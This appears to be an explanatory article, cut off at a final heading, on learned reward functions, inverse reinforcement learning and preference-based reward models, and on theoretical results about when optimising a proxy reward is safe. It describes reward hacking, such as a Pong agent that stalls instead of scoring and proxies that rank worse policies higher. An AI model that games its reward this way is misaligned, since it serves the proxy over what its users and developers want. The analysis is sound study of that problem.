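# Learned reward functions: whether to maximise them, and how to test the policies trained on them

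## What is a learned reward function, and what is it for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward function scores each action the program might take in each situation. In a board game the reward function is easy to write down, because the rules define what counts as winning. Nobody has a formula for most tasks people would like machines to do, such as cleaning a table, summarising a report or driving considerately. For about 25 years, researchers have tried to work one out from what people do and what they say they prefer. The result is a learned reward function. Developers usually then train a second program to score highly on it, and people disagree about how far to trust that second step.

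### Return and visit counts

The program that acts is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a trained neural network. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the policy receives a reward. The policy's *return* is the expected sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

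A sweeping robot can either sweep or wait, and its floor is either dirty or clean. Sweeping a dirty floor makes it clean at the next step, and a clean floor stays clean. The owner values a clean floor at 2 points a step and subtracts 1 point for each sweep because it uses the battery. So sweeping a dirty floor earns −1, waiting on a dirty floor 0, sweeping a clean floor 1 and waiting on a clean floor 2. The floor starts dirty and γ is ½. A robot that sweeps once and then waits earns −1, followed by 2 at every later step. After discounting, those later rewards are 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which add up to 2, so the robot's return is 1.

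There is a second way to get that number, and a good deal of theory rests on it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the *visit count* F(s,a) of a policy as the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with each occasion discounted according to when it happens. The return is then

return = sum over all s and a of R(s,a) × F(s,a)

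where R(s,a) is the reward. Nothing deep is going on here. The return adds up rewards step by step; the formula collects all the steps that involve the same state and action, takes out the reward they share, and leaves the discounted number of occurrences. For the sweeper it works out like this:

| Policy | Dirty, sweep (−1) | Dirty, wait (0) | Clean, sweep (1) | Clean, wait (2) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
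| Sweep until clean, then wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin while dirty, wait once clean | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always sweep | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wait | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row of visit counts adds up to 2, so changing the policy only shifts visits from some cells to others. The return is a weighted sum of the visit counts, with the rewards as the weights.

The same terms apply to a language model. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The environment only appends the token to the text. The reward is missing from their description, and somebody has to build it from data.

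### Learning a reward from demonstrations

The older method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as finding the unknown reward function for which a given behaviour is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer of their method, uses driving as its example. Writing a reward for good driving by hand would mean listing everything that matters and deciding exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. IRL estimates those weights from recordings of human drivers.

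In a small environment whose workings are known, the method expresses the demonstrator's choices as linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. If the demonstrator is acting optimally, then in every state the chosen action must lead to at least as much expected long-term reward as any other action would, and each such requirement gives one inequality. Far too many reward functions satisfy them all, including the one that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards that put the demonstrated action well ahead of the next best one, and for rewards that are small and mostly zero.

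When there is only a finite set of recordings of the demonstrator, the algorithm treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed, and finds the weights in a loop. It picks weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy produced so far by as much as possible, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, and repeats.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm, a loop of this kind, stops after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward. The algorithm may never recover that reward. It uses the learned reward only to find the policy, so the learned reward doesn't have to be correct and isn't needed afterwards.

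### Learning a reward from comparisons

Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can perform the task. Nobody can show a simulated robot which forces to apply at each joint to turn a backflip, but almost anyone can tell a better backflip from a worse one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgements (or, in more recent practice, those of other AI systems) how to score behaviour.

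What connects the scores to the answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward model's total score for clip A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

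Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. If the model gave A 73% and the person chose A, the loss is about 0.31. If the person had chosen B, the loss would be about 1.31, and training would pull the two scores together. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. Christiano and colleagues fixed the scale by normalising the rewards. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

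The whole procedure has four phases, which *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) sets out in order:

1. The current policy, at first a random one, acts in the environment, and the system stores stretches of its behaviour.
2. A person (or an artificial stand-in) compares pairs of these stretches.
3. The system fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards, exactly as it would on real ones.

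The cycle then repeats, because the improved policy gets into situations that nobody has yet judged. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it kept the same rally going endlessly.

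Gathering comparisons throughout training produced good results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the researchers hid the true score from the learner, and 700 human comparisons brought the policy close to the level reached by training on that score. Atari games were harder. After 5,500 human comparisons, the method matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers could check that result only by watching the videos, because they had no formula for a backflip.

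Developers of language models now use this pipeline on text. People or other models compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, developers can use rule-based rewards instead. For more open-ended work, they also have models grade answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria.

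### Proxies, true rewards and reference policies

All these rewards are *proxy rewards* because they stand in for the *true reward*, the function that would express what the designers or users want. Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward written down. The term "proxy reward" covers hand-written functions as well as learned ones, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it that way.

Suppose the owner of the sweeping robot cannot measure cleanliness and instead gives the robot one point per sweep. If the robot sweeps until the floor is clean and then waits, its return is 1 on both this proxy and the true reward. If it sweeps forever, its proxy return rises to 2 and its true return falls to 0. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* when some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers the return on the other.

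Training usually starts from an existing policy, called the *reference policy*, and developers try to keep the trained policy from straying too far from it. For a language model, the reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning. *Correlated Proxies* counts a policy optimised for the proxy as reward hacking when its true return is lower than the reference policy's. By this definition, the robot that never stops sweeping is reward hacking if its reference policy was the coin toss, which has a true return of 2/3.

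The usual measure of distance from the reference policy is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). Each possible output has one probability under the trained policy and another under the reference policy. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows quickly when the trained policy often produces outputs that the reference policy hardly ever produced, whether or not those outputs are better.

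### Why not simply copy people?

If demonstrations of good behaviour are available, training a policy to imitate them directly is simpler than learning a reward function and then training a policy on it. Advocates of learned rewards give two reasons for learning the reward function anyway.

A policy trained to imitate demonstrations is limited by how good they are. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that ordinary IRL has the same weakness, because it looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. They instead ranked the demonstrations from worst to best and used the Bradley-Terry loss to fit a reward that gives higher totals to higher-ranked ones. A reward of zero everywhere, which ordinary IRL allows, doesn't fit the rankings because it gives every demonstration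 the same total. The reward model learns what improves from the worst demonstration to the best, and a policy trained on it can continue that improvement beyond the best one. On Atari games and simulated robots, the trained policy often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. In the robot experiments, the rankings came from the true scores, so they were probably more accurate than a human judge's would be.

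The other reason is that a reward should hold up better than a copied policy when circumstances change. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the sweeping robot is on a floor with a stain that no sweeping removes, a copy of the sweep-until-clean policy sweeps forever, for a return of −2, while a policy trained afresh on the owner's reward waits and gets 0. In experiments, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recovered rewards on which they could still train working policies after the environment's dynamics had changed considerably, and did much better at this than earlier methods.

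But the benefit depends on having inferred the right reward. A function that gives 1 point for sweeping a dirty floor and 1 for waiting on a clean one would fit the robot's behaviour on the original floor, but a policy trained on it would also scrub at the stain for ever. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can in principle transfer where a copied policy is tied to the dynamics it came from, but that demonstrations in a single environment only partly determine the reward.

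### The reward as objective, or as a means

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues turned the pipeline into a research programme for making AI systems do what their users intend. The system learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and works out how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. On this view the learned reward is the objective. They assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If both hold, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. Separating the goal from the method also means that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the system is optimising for, and that a developer can switch to a more capable learning algorithm without teaching the goal again. Leike and colleagues added that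 success was not guaranteed, and listed testing among several ways to establish trust in a system before it is used.

Skalse and colleagues took a different view, calling learned rewards "auxiliaries to policy learning". They had proved that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A learned reward will practically never rank every policy as the true reward does. They concluded that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommended treating reward learning as "a means of learning a policy in a safe and controlled setting", and validating the policy before deploying it.

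They said their definition of hackability was arguably too strict, because it counts any possible reversal, however unlikely it is to occur in training. They also accepted that, with some care, developers had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

The two positions are easy to confuse because both have a developer fit a reward, train a policy on it and test the result. They differ on whether a higher score means a better policy. If the learned reward is the objective, it does, so a stronger optimiser helps. If the learned reward is only a means of training a policy, the score is no evidence that the policy is fit to release, and a stronger optimiser may produce a worse one. The case for release then has to rest on validation, which Skalse and colleagues mentioned in half a sentence without saying what it should consist of.

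## How much can behaviour and preferences reveal about what people want?

Leike and colleagues' case for treating the learned reward as the objective depends on a model learning people's intentions accurately enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) describes two obstacles. First, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell them apart however long they watch. Second, inferring any of them requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people's actions follow from their preferences, and no simple assumption of this kind is quite true of people.

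### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Any constant reward, like the zero reward, makes every policy optimal. Constant rewards are easy to spot, but some varying rewards have the same effect. Suppose the sweeping robot earns 2 points for sweeping a dirty floor, 0 for waiting on one, and −2 at every step on a clean floor. Sweeping the floor earns 2, but the later penalties add up to 2 × (½ + ¼ + …) = 2. The total is 0 whether the robot cleans the floor at once, later or never. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a reward *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return, and note that some trivial rewards are not constant.

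Adding this trivial reward to the owner's reward produces something that looks quite different:

| Reward | Dirty, sweep | Dirty, wait | Clean, sweep | Clean, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Trivial | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The owner values a clean floor, but the sum rewards the act of cleaning and gives nothing for a floor that is already clean. Every policy has the same return under both reward functions, so anyone who inferred the owner's wishes from the bottom row would get them wrong without seeing a mistake in the robot's behaviour.

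This is an example of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ is 0 for a dirty floor and 4 for a clean one. Each step adds γΦ(s′), where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the state the step leads to. The next step subtracts Φ(s′), which discounting reduces to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Over a whole run, only −Φ(starting state) is left. This is the same for every policy, so the optimal policies stay optimal.

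Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies either. But adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking unless the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities. For example, in a game that the player can end early, an extra point per step gives the player a reason to keep playing.

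### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains given unlimited data from people who behave exactly as the behavioural model describes. For demonstrations, they considered the three standard models in IRL. An *optimal* demonstrator always takes a best action. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best long-run return available after that action and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. A *causal-entropy-maximising* demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

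| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward splits among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for transitions that cannot come up |
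| Error-free comparisons of clips | Scale and impossible transitions at least; in some environments, everything except the order and signs of the rewards |

When an action can have more than one outcome, different ways of dividing reward among the outcomes can lead to the same behaviour. If sweeping works half the time, 4 points for success and 0 for failure average the same as 2 points either way, so the demonstrator would behave the same in both cases.

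Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If a person prefers A to B 95% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model estimates the reward gaps as about 3 and 1. Someone who never errs picks A over B and B over C every time, so their choices reveal only the order. The order isn't enough to choose between options when outcomes are uncertain. With gaps of 3 and 1, a coin toss between A and C is better than getting B for certain, but with the gaps reversed it is worse.

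Real comparisons fall well short of the conditions for the strong result for clips, which requires people to compare clips of different lengths, including empty ones, and to make errors in exactly the assumed pattern. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a Bradley-Terry model recovers differences in reward only across the range of comparisons in the data. People might judge a clip by adding up its rewards, as the standard model assumes, or by how far the choices in it fell short of the best ones available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites work showing that the second model makes rewards easier to identify.

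How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what developers use the reward for. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, positive rescaling and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected value. So the ambiguity left by Boltzmann-rational demonstrations is harmless if developers train the policy in the same environment. The ambiguity left by purely optimal demonstrations is worse, because two rewards can agree on the best policy but rank the others differently, and training often stops short of the best policy.

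### Using the reward in a different environment

When the floor has the stain that sweeping can't remove, a policy trained on the owner's reward waits. A policy trained on the reward in the bottom row of the table above, which gives 1 for every sweep of a dirty floor, would keep sweeping forever, even though the two rewards were interchangeable on the original floor.

The figure of 1 is wrong mainly because it assumed that sweeping always leads to a clean floor. On the stained floor, a sweep leads from dirty to dirty, and the potential shaping formula correctly gives −1 for that transition. Making the reward depend on the next state as well doesn't solve the inference problem. Sweeps never fail on the original floor, so the reward for a failed sweep could be anything.

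Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this. Whatever the true reward and the dynamics in training and deployment, a reward function can fit the training environment as well as the true one does and still give any average reward in deployment, chosen separately for each state and action where the dynamics differ. Even the small differences between a simulator and a real robot are enough. Skalse and colleagues note that the theorem relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. It rules out a guarantee that learned rewards will transfer, but they sometimes do, and Fu and colleagues recovered rewards that still worked after the dynamics changed.

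More varied data helps. If the owner had once left a stain alone while demonstrating, that would have ruled out the bottom row. Knowing something about the form of the reward can also help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition on the dynamics under which demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to an added constant.

### Tea, coffee and the sign of a preference

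All these results take the behavioural model as given. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 88% of the time, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap in reward multiplied by a rationality parameter β. The gap is then ln(0.88/0.12)/β, or about 2/β. If β is 1, tea is worth about 2 points more than coffee. If β is 2, the person chooses more consistently for a given gap, so a gap of about 1 is enough to produce the same 88%. If β is −1, the person tends to pick what they like less, and tea is worth about 2 points less than coffee. Observing more choices between tea and coffee cannot show which value of β is right, because all three predict the same 88%.

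If β is positive, not knowing its size is a fairly mild problem. If the same person picks coffee over water 73% of the time, the gap between coffee and water is about 1/β, half the first gap, whatever β is. This holds only if β is the same for both choices. A person who thinks hard about one decision and hardly at all about another could make the same choices while having quite different preferences. A negative β is more serious because it reverses the inferred preferences, and a machine acting on those would bring the person coffee.

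### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour, as scientists often do with competing explanations, fails to identify what the person wants. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain the person if the planner, given that reward function, outputs what the person does. Their argument assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would not help. Any reward function can still be part of an explanation, because some planner ignores its input and outputs the person's behaviour.

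They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Since running the planner on the reward yields the behaviour, no explanation can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. But three absurd explanations are hardly any longer:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs their behaviour regardless.
- The person gets 1 point for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
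- The person loses 1 point for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has a counterpart that predicts the same behaviour, using the opposite reward and a planner that reverses it again. The counterpart is longer by about one minus sign, so a preference for short programs can't distinguish a tea drinker who wants tea from one who wants coffee but always fails to get it.

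Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. Their argument doesn't need this conjecture, because even a short sensible explanation would have an equally short twin with the opposite reward. The argument does depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. They exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, like putting a minus sign in front of a reward, have short programs.

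### What modest assumptions can do

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough to infer what people want. In the drinks example, it is enough to assume that people usually pick what they like better, because this rules out negative values of β and, with them, the coffee lover.

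Other assumptions allow more to be inferred from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a recent result that a reward is exactly identifiable if some policy is known to have an expected reward of zero in every state, for example if doing nothing is known to be worth nothing. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) considered people who are still learning a task. They assumed either that the learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero or that the learner settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour. They proved guarantees for some inference methods in these settings and showed that others can have none.

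Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct behavioural model gives a nearly correct reward. Their first answer was no. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The trick is to make the person slightly odd at precisely the recorded actions. They thought this unlikely to happen in practice, and showed that a condition called strong log-concavity rules it out. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Under this condition

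expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Improving the model then lowers the limit on the error in proportion. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations. They also found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

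### Which errors in the behavioural model are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors each standard model tolerates. Using the wrong positive β in the Boltzmann model is harmless because it only rescales the reward. The same is true of the weight on unpredictability in the causal-entropy model. If the aim is only to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model tolerates much larger errors, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The optimality model tolerates no error.

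None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that, however small the error, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be even roughly correct, though they had at first presumed that a nearly correct value would be enough. In the sweeping robot example, suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.5 and the algorithm assumes 0.49. Potential shaping at 0.49, with a potential of 1,000 for a clean floor, changes the owner's four rewards from −1, 0, 1 and 2 to 489, 0, −509 and −508. At 0.49 it is still best to clean the floor and then wait, so this reward fits the owner's demonstrations. At 0.5 that policy has a return of −19, and the best policy is never to clean. This is because the error of 0.01, multiplied by the potential of 1,000, creates a penalty of 10 points for every step that ends with a clean floor.

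Small errors in the observed behaviour can also invalidate the guarantee. Someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards without regard to their size, so these two people's rewards are as far apart as possible. Confusing the two does little harm if the person barely cares, but it could do a great deal if they care a lot and are choosing badly.

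Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues mostly about what to assume at the start. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity that produced 489 and −509. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by squared differences, since a tiny reward and its negative are close by that measure but rank policies in opposite orders. But they concede that restricting the set of candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set. An algorithm biased towards small rewards, for example, would be unlikely to choose 489. The optimistic result is therefore most useful where designers already know a good deal about the form of the reward, and of little use to someone fitting a large neural network to observed behaviour.

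Large errors in the model of human behaviour make reward inference worse even in simple experiments. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards, once using the correct type of bias and once assuming everyone was Boltzmann-rational. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves, some of which made it easier. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the larger reward wasn't worth much more.

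The observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives the example of someone who seems to prefer staying at home but has childcare duties or no usable transport. Better models of human error wouldn't correct this mistake about the person's options. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, examining the learned reward, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and training policies with methods that allow for errors in the reward.

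## Can an imperfect reward ever be safe to maximise?

A reward learned from people will almost always be somewhat wrong. The error would do no harm if every policy change that raised the learned reward also raised the true reward or left it unchanged. Skalse and colleagues asked which pairs of rewards have this property.

### A robot with three rooms

Their definition compares two rewards over a given set of policies in a given environment. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the returns of policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

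J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. Ties are harmless: a proxy may give two policies the same score when one of them is truly better, as long as it never prefers the worse one.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward gives each room a value, and the return is the total value of the rooms cleaned. Values are listed here in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

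| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | The ignored room is never worth more than a room that counts |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | Cleaning more rooms is always worth more than cleaning fewer |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen, which is worth more than both |

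So a proxy can safely leave out one room but not two, and it can safely treat the rooms as equal unless one is worth more than the other two combined. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail it includes. A designer who doesn't know the true values can't check this.

### Why randomness removes the safe cases

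The two safe rows are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Trained policies usually choose their actions with some probability, and allowing such policies makes the pair in the first row hackable. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The attic-only robot scores higher on the proxy, 1 to 0.9, but its true return is only 1, against 1.9 for the other. A similar comparison shows that the pair in the third row is hackable too.

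Skalse and colleagues proved that if two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies that contains an *open set*, and neither gives every policy in the set the same return, then they rank all the policies in the set identically. Roughly, a set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, whatever its dynamics.

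The proof depends on return being a weighted sum of visit counts. For the cleaning robot, the probabilities of cleaning the three rooms do the job of visit counts, so each policy is a point in a cube:

1. Under either reward, all the policies with the same return as a given policy lie on a flat plane through its point.
2. If the planes for the two rewards differ, they cross at that point. Between them is a wedge in which one return is higher than at the point and the other is lower.
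3. An open set contains policies on every side of the point, so some of them fall in the wedge and the pair is hackable. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.7) lowers the return on the proxy [1, 1, 0] from 1 to 0.9 and raises the true return from 1.5 to 1.6.
4. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same plane at that point. Because return is linear, the planes then match everywhere, so the two rewards agree on which policies tie.
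5. They must also agree on which side of each plane is better, since otherwise every gain under one would be a loss under the other. So they rank all policies identically.

Action probabilities and visit counts generally differ, so the full proof also has to show that if the probabilities can vary freely in a small region, the visit counts can too.

Skalse and colleagues say in their abstract that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This summary of the result leaves out pairs that rank all policies in the same order, such as the sweeping robot owner's reward and its potential-shaped version.

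### Smaller sets of policies

Reversals can still occur when a developer leaves out policies that training would never produce, such as very poor or very erratic ones. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], one robot always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen, for a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2. Another cleans the attic 98% of the time and the other two rooms always, for a proxy return of 1.98 and a true return of 2.98. Both policies are near-optimal on the proxy and near-deterministic. Skalse and colleagues proved that the theorem covers the set of all near-optimal policies and the set of all near-deterministic ones, because each contains an open set. The set of all policies close to a given reference policy also contains an open set, so the theorem covers it too.

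Finite sets of policies are different because a wedge can miss every policy in them. If the robot has to be deterministic, for example, only the corners of the cube remain. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set whose policies don't all have the same visit counts, and any true reward, there is a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They gradually change the true reward until two policies tie, just before their order reverses, and the reward at that point is a safe proxy. In the cleaning example, lowering the kitchen's value from 1 produces the first such tie at exactly 0, which gives [1, 1, 0]. Below 0, the proxy would rank the bedroom alone above the attic and kitchen together.

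The method is of little practical use because it starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. It may also allow very little change to that reward. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings of the policies could come from some reward. In each of the 12, only two of the six pairs of policies could be made to tie without giving every policy the same return.

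Large neural networks fall between the two cases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 different ten-token texts, and each is a separate state with its own action probabilities. No network has enough parameters to adjust all of these probabilities independently, so the policies it can represent don't contain an open set, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. A proxy may still be hackable on these policies. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets that contain no open set, and a proxy that is safe on one of them is hackable on another.

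### From the theorem to the recommendation

Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that a bad change of policy exists, but the safety of training depends on whether the optimiser makes that change. The theorem therefore doesn't justify their step from "almost certainly hackable" to "cannot be safely optimized".

In the last example, the true return falls from 2.98 to 2 if the robot gives up the kitchen to clean the attic 2% more often. But the robot can always clean all three rooms, which gets the highest possible return on both rewards, so training on the proxy gives it no incentive to stop cleaning the kitchen.

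A robot whose rooms compete for its battery has a reason to neglect the rooms its reward ignores. In *Consequences of misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the features that matter can push the true reward arbitrarily low. Their main assumptions are that each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before and requires giving up more of the other features. The policy then keeps sacrificing the features the proxy ignores for smaller and smaller gains in those it counts. This is a stronger conclusion than hackability, but it requires conditions that Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not.

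The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that have a low proxy return but a high true return. Skalse and colleagues regard most of these as harmless because training is very unlikely to find them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. They do worry about simple policies of this sort, because training might find one early, and its good behaviour could persuade developers to trust a proxy that later makes the policy worse. The definition also ignores the size of a loss, so losing a hundredth of a point of true return makes a pair hackable just as a disaster does. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could disregard small losses, or weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it.

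Skalse and colleagues left probability out because so little is known about the path that training takes, but they note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite a case in which better tuning of a learning algorithm led a simulated running robot to discover cartwheels, and it beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. They also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

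The theorem does support a weaker claim. If a proxy isn't equivalent to the true reward, nobody can rule out, without further knowledge, that more training on it will make the policy worse. That justifies the recommendation to validate policies before deploying them, but it doesn't settle how much validation a policy needs, which depends on how likely a bad change is and how much damage it could do.

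Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is bound to be hackable as a proxy for everything the robot's owner cares about, including the cat and the carpet. They infer that a reward has to encode people's broad values or risk being hacked, and suggest that methods which don't maximise a reward may be more promising. But even if the reward is hackable in principle, a dishwashing robot with few abilities may never find a way to increase it that harms the cat.

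### How bad could it get?

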